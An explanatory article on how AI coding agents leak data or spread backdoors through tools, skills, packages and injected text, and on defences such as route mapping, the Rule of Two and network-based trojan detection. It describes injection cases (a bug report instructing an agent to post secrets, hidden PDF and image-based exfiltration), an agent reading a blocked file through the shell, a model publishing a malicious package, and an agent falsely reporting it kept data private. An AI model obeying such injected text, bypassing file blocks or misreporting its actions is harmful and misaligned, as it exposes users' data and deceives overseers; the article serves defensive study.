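# Data leaks and backdoors through AI agent toolchains, and why small-model tests miss them

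## Agents, their tools and the software supply chain

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results. The software around the model, its harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions. An agent's toolchain is everything it loads or calls to do its work: tools, tool servers, skills, plugins, instruction files, packages and build systems. Strangers write much of this material. The software supply chain consists of the packages, people and build systems through which code reaches those who run it. A coding agent draws on this chain and also adds to it, because the code it commits can end up in packages that other people install.

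Two kinds of harm matter when judging such an agent. Exfiltration means moving private data somewhere its owner did not allow. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, in software or in a model, that serves someone other than the user. It often stays inactive until an input or condition, called a trigger, switches it on.

Older chat models posed less of this risk because a person had to carry out every action, whereas an agent takes most actions itself. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how a model without tools lists the steps and leaves the user the slow work of carrying them out by hand.

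### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a reported bug in a small web application that exports dates in the wrong format. The agent sends the model other text along with that request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: base instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command may reach), the user's standing instructions, the working directory and, last, the request. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. So before any work starts, the agent already trusts the company that trained the model, the maker of the harness and whoever wrote the tool definitions. Trust here means only that the agent acts on their text, or runs their code, without a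 check.

The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call. The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. A single turn can include hundreds of these calls, according to Bolin, and each new prompt begins with the old one. A sentence that entered at the third call is still there at the fortieth, unless the harness has compacted the conversation into a shorter version by then.

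In the date task, the agent's first calls list the project's files and open the export module. The agent is now relying on everyone who has ever committed to the repository. Repositories also hold text meant for agents. AGENTS.md, an open format for a file of build steps, test commands and conventions, is used by more than 60,000 open-source projects. Agents read the file nearest to the code they are editing and try to run the test commands in it. A user's explicit request overrides the file, but few users will override a line they haven't read. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the format, says the file cannot guarantee how an agent behaves. Enforcement should come from automated build checks, sandboxes and branch protection, which limits who can change the main copy of the code.

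Next the agent fetches the bug report from an issue tracker. It does this through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. The application that runs the agent requests each server's list of tools and puts each tool's name, plain-language description and parameters in the prompt. The model picks a tool from those descriptions. By making this call, the agent trusts both the server's author and the unknown person who filed the report.

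The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) warn in its specification that tools amount to arbitrary code execution, and that hosts should distrust descriptions of tool behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. They add that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The harness may not enforce it either. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and Bolin says MCP servers are responsible for their own guardrails. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) points out that a server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it, so approval offers no lasting guarantee.

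The team may also have installed a skill for handling dates. A skill is a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task. Under the open Agent Skills format, the agent starts with only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads and follows the full instructions, running the bundled scripts if needed. A skill with a harmless description can therefore give the agent harmful instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format, warns that a malicious skill could direct the agent to exfiltrate data, and advises reading all the bundled files before installing a skill from a less trusted source.

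Plugins package several of these parts together. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin is a directory that can hold skills, MCP servers, definitions of helper agents and hooks. Most plugins come from a marketplace, a catalogue that lists them and where to fetch each one. Plugins run code with the user's privileges. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as after every edit, and the model does not control them. A harmful hook runs regardless of the model's size or how careful it is, so a test of the model's judgement will miss it.

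To fix the bug, the agent decides to install a date library from npm, the main public registry from which developers' machines automatically install JavaScript packages. A package usually depends on others, which depend on more, so the agent is now trusting the maintainers of all of them. For years, npm's install command also ran setup scripts from any of these packages. GitHub, which runs npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default to Stop Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026).

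That changed in July 2026, when GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced version 12 of npm, which no longer runs the scripts unless someone has allowed them. The release also blocks packages from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user opts in. This is an improvement, but it leaves gaps that matter for agents. Developers approve packages with a command that writes an allowlist into the project's package.json file, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). A coding agent can usually run commands and edit that file, so the protection depends on the rule about who may approve packages. The project's own scripts still run, as the blogger Robert notes. A package that did nothing at installation can also run malicious code later, when the program loads it.

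The agent then runs the tests, which loads the new library. The library and the repository's code execute together, with whatever access the agent has. The tests pass and the agent commits the fix.

From here on, other people are trusting the agent. A reviewer may read the change. A build system then automatically tests and packages the project's code, and may publish a new version to the registry. Publishing requires proof of identity. Some projects use "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts the build platform's identity. Robert observes that this works only with the large platforms and that maintainers elsewhere still depend on tokens, which work much like passwords.

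### Why text can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. Suppose the report about the dates ends with a paragraph that asks any agent that opens it to post a copy of the project's settings file in a public reply. A developer would see at once that this has nothing to do with dates. But the agent receives the paragraph in the same prompt as the legitimate request, and it can open the settings file and use a tool to post replies.

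The weakness arises because the harness joins the request, the bug report, the skill and the tool output into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and the model computes its next output from all of them. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP response as "data to the protocol but instructions to the LLM". Role labels help, since developers train models to give some messages more weight than others. But a label is another input to the same computation, so it does not isolate the choice of the next tool call from the bug report, whereas a well-built database query keeps a customer's name from running as a command.

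Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the same fault as a matter of rank. An agent should give priority to its developer, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last the surrounding environment. Most implementations trust text from the environment far more than its rank allows, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion". In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traced every attack on the tool layer to this cause, though only one person classified the papers, so the finding calls for some caution. The diagnosis fits the bug report reasonably well, because the agent may act on the report's text even though its author has no standing in the project.

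Yang and colleagues stress that any outside text that steers a coding agent inherits the developer's privileges. The attacker needs no password, only a place to put text that the agent will read. To leak data, the agent must also have access to private data and an outbound channel, which is any action that can carry data outside, such as a web request, an email or a commit.

### How leaks and backdoors feed each other

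A backdoor can exfiltrate credentials, and an attacker can use those credentials to put backdoors in more software. Suppose the date library contains a backdoor. When the tests load the library, the backdoor searches the developer's machine for credentials and sends them to the attacker. One of them is a token that can publish packages. The attacker uses it to release a new version of a package that the developer maintains, with the backdoor inside. This exposes everyone who updates to that version, including some who will have publishing tokens that the attacker can use in the same way.

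Data leaks and backdoors can each lead to the other. A prompt injection that leaks a single access token, without any malicious code, is enough to let someone publish a backdoor. A tester who looks only for leaked documents, or only for suspicious code, can therefore miss half of an attack.

GitHub's changes to npm interrupt the loop at two points. Turning install scripts off makes it harder for a new package to run code when it is installed. GitHub has also begun to retire the most sensitive uses of access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, which makes a stolen token less useful. Neither change would stop an agent from writing a backdoor into the project's own code and committing it.

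### Five origins

Someone who finds private data in a public place, or a backdoor in a commit, has to work out how it got there. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) lists data leakage among the incidents that have already occurred where people use MCP and agents. The leaked data or backdoor has five possible origins, which call for different checks.

The bug report is an example of an attack through outside text. The model and all the components may be exactly what their makers intended, and the attacker has only written something where the agent would read it.

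A malicious component is a part of the toolchain that someone built or altered to do harm. Yang and colleagues cite reports from February 2026 of 1,184 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, roughly a fifth of the skills there. Malicious skills are hard to separate cleanly from outside text, because both can work through words that the agent follows. In practice, they differ because someone has to install a skill, and a check at that point could stop it.

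A poisoned model carries the backdoor in its weights, the numbers set during training. The backdoor can stay inactive through thousands of sessions, and Chu cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove such backdoors. Testing a different model helps little unless the two models share an ancestor or learned from the same tainted data, because otherwise the second model need not contain the same backdoor.

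An agent can leak data by mistake, without an attacker. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that invents a tool parameter and so sends sensitive data to a public log. They distinguish such failures from attacks but acknowledge that the two overlap in practice, because an injected document can cause a model to act while mistaken about what it is allowed to do.

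Finally, an agent may choose to carry out an attack as a way to finish its task. This was mostly a theoretical worry until 2026, when a Claude model published a malicious package during a security exercise, as Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes another agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It can be hard to tell such a choice from a mistake. Anthropic first said that its model had mistaken the real internet for a simulation, but after a longer study it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

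Chu says defenders should plan for dishonesty from six kinds of actor: developers, operators, users, other agents, suppliers and anyone who writes into the environment. The list is useful when there is an attacker, but even if all six are honest, the agent can leak a file by mistake or plant a backdoor because that looked like the way to complete the job. Vetting suppliers and filtering inputs will not rule out these failures, so someone has to observe what the agent does.

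### Testing on a smaller model

People often run safety tests on a smaller or weaker model than the one whose behaviour they want to judge. Such a test is called a small-model evaluation.

The obvious reason to test with a small model is its lower cost. According to Bolin, running the model is the main expense in an agent loop. Because the harness sends the growing history back at every call, the computation rises with the square of the conversation's length unless the provider can reuse earlier work. With hundreds of calls in a run and many runs for each version of a test, a cheaper model becomes very attractive. Small models also tend to answer faster, so a tester can correct a faulty test and repeat it the same day.

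Many small models have open weights that anyone can download. A researcher can then keep one version fixed, examine its internal workings, or train a backdoor into it to see whether a detection method finds it. Outsiders can do much less of this with a model they can reach only through a company's servers. Small models are also safer to test. A strong agent in a badly sealed test can do real damage, as the incidents of 2026 showed, and a weaker one is less likely to do so.

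People also rely on small-model evaluations unintentionally, because published results become outdated. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves the goal defined by the test. Narayan and colleagues cite a rate of 72.8% for malicious tool descriptions against OpenAI's o1-mini, and one above 90% for chains of individually innocent tool calls against GPT-4.1. Both models are far weaker than those developers were using at the end of 2026, so applying these figures to a current agent means judging it by a weaker model's results.

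If a small model receives the tainted bug report and stops without leaking anything, it may have recognised the injected paragraph and ignored it. It may also have lost track of the task before reaching the step where a leak was possible, in which case a more capable model might have leaked the data. The opposite error is possible too, since a small model may fall for a trick that a larger one would refuse. A tester may be able to conclude more about a larger model from a clean result on a small one for some of the five origins than for others.

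## Mapping the routes by which data can leave

Mapping the routes by which data can leave requires no test runs. An agent's harness and permissions determine which files it can open, whose text it reads and where it can send data, whether a small or a large model picks the tool calls. It makes sense to map these routes first so that testers can use the expensive runs on the routes that are open.

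In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An injection attack that steals data needs all three, so removing any one of them stops it.

People often build the trifecta by accident, because MCP encourages them to combine tools from different makers and nobody looks at the combination as a whole. Sometimes a single tool provides all three parts. Willison points to GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed what it had read.

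### Three lists

Take the agent from the date-export task again, and suppose it runs on the developer's laptop with everything the developer has.

The agent can read four kinds of private data: the company's private code, a settings file with passwords for live services, the customer database and the developer's mailbox. Fixing the bug requires only the code, but the list has to include everything the agent could reach. That includes files that one tool blocks but another might open. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused by default to open files that a project keeps out of version control, but Gemini, the model inside it, worked out that it could read such a file through the shell, as Willison recounts in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

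Outside text reaches the agent through bug reports, web pages and package documentation. Malicious tool servers and skills are another source, and they need a separate check before anyone installs them. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks or takes summaries from another agent, the list of sources should include those too, because a summary of a stranger's bug report is still partly the stranger's text.

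The agent can send data out through five channels: web requests, comments on the public issue tracker, commits to a public repository, email, and images in its replies, which the developer's chat window loads automatically. Images are easy to overlook, but loading one sends a request to the server in its address, and the address can also contain data. Willison adds that even a link can send data out if the user clicks it.

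A database write can leak data whenever a stranger can read the record. In a demonstration against the MCP server of Supabase, a database company, a support ticket contained instructions to copy private records into the same ticket, where its author could read them. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which would have closed this channel as well as protecting the database from damage.

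A route for an injection attack needs one item from each list, so the example has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations. One is the attack from the previous section, in which a bug report contains an instruction to post the settings file in a public reply. If the team removes every outbound channel except comments on the issue tracker, 12 combinations remain (4 × 3 × 1), including the bug-report attack. Data from all four private sources can still leak through those comments, and text from any of the three outside sources can start the leak. Because the count is a product, it reaches zero only when one of the lists is empty.

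Counting the routes helps show which cuts are useful, but the count doesn't measure risk. Some of the 60 routes would be hard to exploit, and one good route is enough to lose everything. In the example, cutting four fifths of the routes didn't make any of the private data safe.

For the combinations that remain, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to trace the path from untrusted text to a harmful effect and find the "independent boundary" that limits it, meaning one that holds even when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. The guide defines the "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. For the date agent, that might be a live password in a public comment, which nobody can reliably take back. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts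 replies. Having a person approve each outgoing reply limits the harm, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to disclose them.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

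- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a record, making a payment or merging code. Willison's trifecta covers data theft but not an agent that wipes a database on an attacker's instruction, while Meta's version includes such damage. The difference matters particularly for coding agents, because a commit can add a backdoor as well as leak private data.

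In Meta's example, an attacker sends a spam message instructing an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The designer could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without a real inbox. To limit C, the designer could let it email only trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. Any of these measures would stop the attack, but each restricts the assistant differently.

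A tester who reads property B as only "private data" will miss some backdoor risks. Suppose the date agent worked on an open-source package, on a machine with no secrets. If strangers' programs install that package automatically, text in a bug report could lead the agent to add a backdoor that reaches all those programs. The rule catches this case only if the right to change the package counts as access to a sensitive system, a reading Meta's wording allows. Otherwise, the agent seems to have only A and C, and so passes.

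An agent that has read a hostile web page keeps property A until it starts a new session, because the page's text stays in the prompt. Meta does allow some changes within a session. For example, an agent may browse the internet first and then gain access to internal systems, provided its ability to communicate is switched off and stays off.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and a design that follows it can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

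### Permitted features that became outbound channels

Listing the channels is harder than it looks, because a channel is often a feature that the maker considered and allowed.

Notion, a company that makes software for shared documents, released agents with version 3.0 of its product in September 2025. Within days, the security firm CodeIntegrity showed that a PDF could make them leak data. In the demonstration, described in The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), a user asked the agent to summarise a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report, and instructions hidden in the file led the agent to send client data to an outside server. The agent was running Claude Sonnet 4, then a leading model. The data left through the agent's web search tool, which accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Requesting a web address also sends out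 the text of that address, so a tool meant to bring information in can also leak it.

Notion improved its detection of injected text and began asking users to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them. It also gave administrators central controls, including a way to turn off web access.

User approval only works if it comes before the action. *Notion AI*, by another security firm, PromptArmor, disclosed a second route in January 2026. Notion's AI could edit a page and insert an image from an outside address. Notion prompted the user to decide whether to trust the site, but by then it had saved the edit and the user's browser had requested the image. The request contained the text of a hiring document, including salary expectations, so the data had leaked regardless of the user's answer. An outside service that sorts incoming reports for Notion had closed the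 report as not applicable. Once Notion's own team learned of it, they deployed a fix within about a day.

Anthropic designed Claude's web fetching to guard against this kind of leak. The chat product stores memories of past conversations, which are private, and has a tool that opens web pages. An injected instruction could make Claude put those memories into a web address, so Anthropic let the tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or the search tool had returned. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found that the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a public page of developer documentation, listed earlier fetch results among the permitted sources of addresses and warned of "residual risk".

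Whoever controls a page also controls its links and can see which ones a visitor follows. So although the agent could not write its own addresses, its choice of link could carry information. A choice among *n* links conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, and *k* such choices convey at most *k* log₂ *n*. With 32 links to choose from, ten requests can carry 50 bits, about enough for a ten-letter name but far too little for a document. Paul's test extracted short facts: the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told him it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. This bound is also why Anthropic suggests capping the number of requests. A cap limits leaks through link choices but would do little for a tool that can compose its own addresses, since a single address can hold a good deal of text.

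Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's mail, chat and files with that user's permissions. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* lists "actions involving other people", such as sending email, among those that need approval. A message to the agent's own user seems to involve nobody else, and Cowork sent such messages without asking. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* explained in May 2026 how files could leak through this exemption. The messages could contain images loaded from outside servers. When the user opened a message, the requests for those images could carry links that let anyone download the user's files.

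PromptArmor put the instructions in a skill file, and the attack worked in all five trials. Cowork normally switched automatically between Claude Opus 4.7 and the less advanced Sonnet 4.6. When the testers selected Opus 4.7 directly, the attack worked again and the agent leaked more documents, because it searched more thoroughly for recent work. A test in automatic mode would have found the route but underestimated how much data could leak through it.

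PromptArmor treated this as a risk of the product's design and directed its advice to customers' administrators, who can limit permissions or block file downloads. If they block downloads, users can view the affected files only in a browser, and cannot print, sync or open them in Word or Excel. Microsoft did fix a separate flaw that let code in Cowork's sandbox reach outside servers, and confirmed the fix on 19 August 2026, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*.

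### Leaks without an attacker

If the date agent never read outside text, all 60 combinations would disappear. But its 4 private sources and 5 outbound channels would still make 20 pairs, and the agent could accidentally leak private data through any of them.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea measured how often this happens. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) reports the first round of tests. The institutes wrote 11 scenarios of routine work, such as onboarding an employee, handling a refund or publishing a blog post. Nobody attacked the agents, and many tasks included written guidelines on what the agents could share. The tools imitated widely used MCP servers, and a second language model played the user. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each of three models in its own test environment,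 for a total of 660 runs.

For each task, the testers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions, some about whether the agent did the job correctly and some about whether it handled data safely. Another model judged the runs, and people checked a tenth of them. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it, which many safety scores don't account for. The testers therefore marked a safety condition "not applicable" when the agent had not reached the relevant step, and left it out of the safety score.

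| Model | Fully safe runs (Singapore / Korea) | Safety conditions met, of those reached | Safety conditions never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed weights | 57% / 35% | 84% / 79% | 4.5% / 16% |
| B: larger, open weights | 36% / 14% | 70% / 60% | 12% / 18% |
| C: smaller, open weights | 14% / 3% | 64% / 60% | 26% / 82% |

The smaller model had the fewest fully safe runs at both institutes. In Korea's middle column, models B and C each met about 60% of the safety conditions they reached, but B reached 365 and C only 47. Model C met just 7% of the correctness conditions in those runs and mostly failed before it had anything to leak, so its safety score is weak evidence that it is safe.

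These numbers are rough. The judging model and the human checkers disagreed on 18% of safety verdicts, partly because the judge sometimes counted reading sensitive data as a leak. Model A's share of fully safe runs differed by 22 percentage points between the institutes, which attributed such gaps to their different set-ups and harnesses. The test included only one small model, so its size may not be the reason it did badly. Still, the gap between A and C is wide at both institutes, so judging errors are unlikely to explain it.

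The problem persists with more capable models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026), the institutes' fuller study, tested three large models in 12 scenarios. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the institute and the set of scenarios. The agents usually reached the risky steps, and many then leaked something. In one scenario, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's details, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the models handled the delivery query perfectly but had no fully safe runs, while the third met every safety condition.

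In one task, which was close to a coding agent's daily work, the agent had to move build settings from a private repository to a public template. The files contained deployment tokens and server keys. Two of the models met every correctness condition, but no model was fully safe in more than 10% of its runs. A tester who checked only whether the new template worked would have passed most of them.

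Baek and colleagues also found that an agent's own account of its behaviour is poor evidence. In a refund scenario, an agent recognised that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, revealed them to the customer, and then reported that it had kept them private. The agent's tool calls and sent messages are better evidence, but finding leaks in them requires specialised methods.

### Cutting a route and what it costs

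Limiting the data an agent can reach is often the easiest way to remove routes. The date agent doesn't need the mailbox, the customer database or the live passwords, and removing them takes the example from 60 combinations to 15, leaving only the private code exposed. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials that work only on non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. OpenAI advises short-lived credentials tied to one task. Limiting the data is harder when the task depends on it, as with an assistant that sorts email.

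Teams can also restrict where the agent may send things, usually with a list of approved destinations. Willison considers outbound channels generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, and makers have usually fixed disclosed flaws there. For a coding agent the price is moderate: it can no longer look up documentation on any site it likes. The difficulty is in choosing the destinations, and Willison has collected several lists that leaked:

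- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker with an account could receive the user's files.
- Superhuman's email assistant could load images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, and a form stores whatever anyone submits.
- Antigravity's default list included a public service for recording web requests.
- Salesforce had approved a domain and let its registration lapse, so researchers bought it.

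In all four cases, the data went to an address on the list. The list named domains, but safety depends on who can read the data that arrives there. A destination is safe to approve only if no stranger can open an account on it, collect data from it or take it over. Many large services that people would readily approve don't meet these conditions.

Removing outside text is harder. After researchers used a support ticket to steal a secret through the coding tool Cursor, Cursor's maker advised users to connect only to trusted content. Willison calls this "pretty difficult" because an attacker can leave text in many places. Meta describes an internal coding agent that reads only material from known authors, with people reviewing whatever the filter wrongly blocks. That may suit a large company working on its own code, but the date agent would lose the public bug reports it is meant to work on.

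Some designs let the agent read outside text but keep that text from steering its actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Willison called "a promising new direction" in April 2025. These designs generally set which tools the agent may use, and for what, from the user's request, and treat everything the agent reads later as data, not instructions. A bug report could then supply the text of an error message but could not add "post a public reply" to the plan.

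How much such a design limits the agent depends on how much of the plan can be made before the agent starts reading. "Summarise this report" needs no further decisions. "Fix the reported bug" is harder, because the agent learns from the report what has to be done, and a strict plan might forbid a library that the fix requires. Outside text can still mislead the agent within its plan. For example, a false description of the bug could lead it to make a harmful change to the code. Application developers also have to build these designs in, so, as Willison points out, they don't help people who assemble their own agent from separately made tools.

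When none of this is acceptable, a person can approve each outgoing action. The date agent could draft its comments and commits and wait for the developer to release them. No data would then leave through those channels without a human decision. Reviewing the drafts takes time and attention, and it protects the data only as long as the developer reads them before approving. The approval must also cover every channel and come before the action takes effect, as the Cowork and Notion flaws showed.

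### Filters that look for injected text

Many makers add a filter, usually a second model, that scans incoming text for injected instructions. This appeals to them because the agent keeps all its features. Notion compares its safeguards to email phishing protection, which works in most situations but isn't perfect. This is a reasonable argument for filters, since few people would give up email because some phishing gets through, and a filter that blocks familiar attacks protects many users who would never have changed a setting.

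Willison objects to vendors advertising filters that catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". If a filter has an independent 95% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, but this probably favours the attacker, who can study the failures and reuse whatever works. The same calculation applies to phishing filters, but a phishing email that gets through still has to fool a person, whereas an agent may act on the injected text at once.

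A filter that is itself a language model can also be manipulated by injected text. PromptArmor notes that such text could cause the model that scanned Notion's uploads to classify a file as safe, and that web pages and other connected sources did not seem to be scanned at all. In *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in September 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

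A filter is worth having on a route that has to stay open, and Meta offers several for use alongside its rule. The route still belongs on the map, because the agent can send data through it whenever the filter fails. A filter also would not have prevented the leaks that the Singapore and Korea institutes recorded, because those runs contained no injected text to detect.

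## Checking the tools, skills and packages an agent loads

Removing routes limits what a harmful component can reach and where it can send data, but the component is still unsafe to load. Before the date agent starts work, someone should check its repository, tool servers, skills, plugins and packages, listed here roughly in the order the agent encounters them.

It helps to check whether each component's harm depends on a decision by the model. A harmful sentence in a skill causes harm only if the model acts on it, so a test with a different model may give a different result. Harmful code in a tool runs whenever a model calls it, however careful the model is.

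### The repository

A reviewer can find harmful instructions in files such as AGENTS.md by reading them.

The settings of Git, the program that records a project's history, are easier to miss. Some specify commands for Git to run, and coding agents use Git constantly. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws that let a repository from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared.

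Git keeps these settings in a hidden folder, so someone who reviews only the source code and instruction files won't see them. Git doesn't normally copy them when it clones a project from a server, so a fresh clone is safer than a folder from a stranger. Opening unfamiliar projects in a sandbox limits the damage if a harmful setting gets through.

### Tool servers

A tool on an MCP server can be harmful in three ways. A misleading tool has text in its description or results that steers the model towards a harmful action. A trojaned tool has a harmless-looking description and returns correct results, but its code also does something harmful. An altered tool was harmless when the user approved it but became harmful when it was changed afterwards.

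The date agent's issue tracker could have any of these faults. Its description might contain an instruction to attach the project's settings file to every request. The description might be clean, but the code might copy private data to a stranger's server. Or the tool might work as described for months until somebody takes over the maintainer's account and releases a malicious version.

A reviewer can look for misleading text by reading every description and a sample of the results, and automated scanners can do the same at scale. Neither can check results the server hasn't returned yet. A reviewer also can't easily predict which wording a given model will act on. Finding that out requires test runs with the model the team will use.

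To guard against a tool changing after approval, the harness can store the description the user approved, compare it with the current one at each connection, and prompt the user to approve the tool again if they differ. This check misses code changes that leave the description the same. If the server runs on the developer's own machine, the team can also pin it to a reviewed version. But the operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without changing anything the agent receives.

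### Why reading descriptions cannot reveal a trojan

*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a trojaned tool *t* by comparing it with the clean original, *t₀*. Both have the same interface (name, description, and input and output formats), so *I(t) = I(t₀)*, and both return the same output for every input *x*, so *O(t, x) = O(t₀, x)*. The only difference is that running *t* also carries out a hidden action, such as sending data out or searching the internal network.

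A check that looks only at the interface and the outputs therefore has the same evidence about the trojan *t* and the clean original *t₀*, so if it flags the trojan, it must also flag the original. A better scanner or a stronger model would have the same problem if it used only this evidence.

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, five detectors did about as well as guessing at telling trojaned tools from clean ones. The tests measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of trojaned tools that a detector flags and the share of clean tools that it passes. Guessing scores 50%. Three scanners that read tool descriptions scored between 48.5% and 50.2%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which read the tools' inputs and outputs, scored 50.2% and 50.1%.

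These scores are for trojans that the researchers built to leave the interface and outputs unchanged. A careless attacker might leave a clue in an error message or an odd result, so scanners may do a little better against real trojans. But a clean scan of the descriptions isn't evidence that the code is safe.

Reviewing the source code could reveal a trojan, since the code is where a trojaned server differs from a clean one. Yuan and colleagues compared ShieldNet with twelve other detectors but not with a full code review, so their results don't show how well a review would work. A reviewer would also have to read the server's dependencies, because an attacker can hide the malicious code in one of them. The maker of a remote server may not publish its code.

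### Watching the network with ShieldNet

ShieldNet detects trojans by the connections a tool makes while it runs. A tool that steals data has to send it somewhere, and Yuan and colleagues reasoned that this must leave traces in the network traffic.

The ShieldNet paper assumes an attacker who controls the code of a server that the agent's owner installs. The attacker might publish a copy of a popular server, break into a maintainer's account or tamper with a dependency. The attacker cannot alter the agent, the model, the operating system or ShieldNet. The paper also assumes that the hidden code runs every time the agent calls the tool, and that the defender can observe all traffic on the agent's machine.

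A proxy on that machine decrypts the web traffic. Another program turns the traffic into a chronological list of events, such as server address lookups and web requests. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on such lists, then uses the list to label the tool call as clean or as a particular kind of attack.

To test it, they took 139 real MCP servers and had a coding agent insert hidden attacks into their tools. The 29 kinds of attack came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. An agent then called each tool in response to realistic requests. The researchers kept a trojaned version only if the captured traffic confirmed that its hidden code had run. This left 24,756 trojaned cases and 1,224 clean ones. They trained the detector on 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109.

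| Detector | What it reads | Clean tools flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool descriptions | 4.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 28.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 26.5% | 78.0% |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 2.2% | 98.7% |

ShieldNet's two figures imply that it caught about 99.6% of the trojaned tools. It also did well on three kinds of attack the researchers left out of its training. The far larger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 often mistook routine messages between machines for an attacker searching the network, and they missed nearly all the encrypted data theft, which resembles the agent's ordinary traffic. ShieldNet had learned from its training which connections a normal tool call makes.

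The headline F1 score of 0.998 is less informative because about 95% of the test cases were malicious. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the detector catches, so one older detector scored 0.974 by flagging everything.

False alarms matter more in real use because nearly all tools will be clean. If a company uses 1,000 tools and one has a trojan, ShieldNet would, at the tested rates, almost certainly flag that tool, along with about 22 clean ones. A security team can investigate that many tools in a one-time check.

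Live monitoring is harder. At the most accurate live setting Yuan and colleagues tested, ShieldNet flagged 2.9% of clean tool calls, or about nine false alarms in a session of 300 clean calls. Its alerts came on average 5.8 seconds after the attack had finished. A faster setting cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but flagged 16.5% of clean calls. At either setting, the data may have leaked before the alert comes. ShieldNet only detects attacks, and Yuan and colleagues leave blocking them to future work.

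The method also depends on decrypting the agent's web traffic. Without decryption, the detector flagged 89.7% of clean tools. A team that wants this check therefore has to run and protect a proxy that can read that traffic, including passwords.

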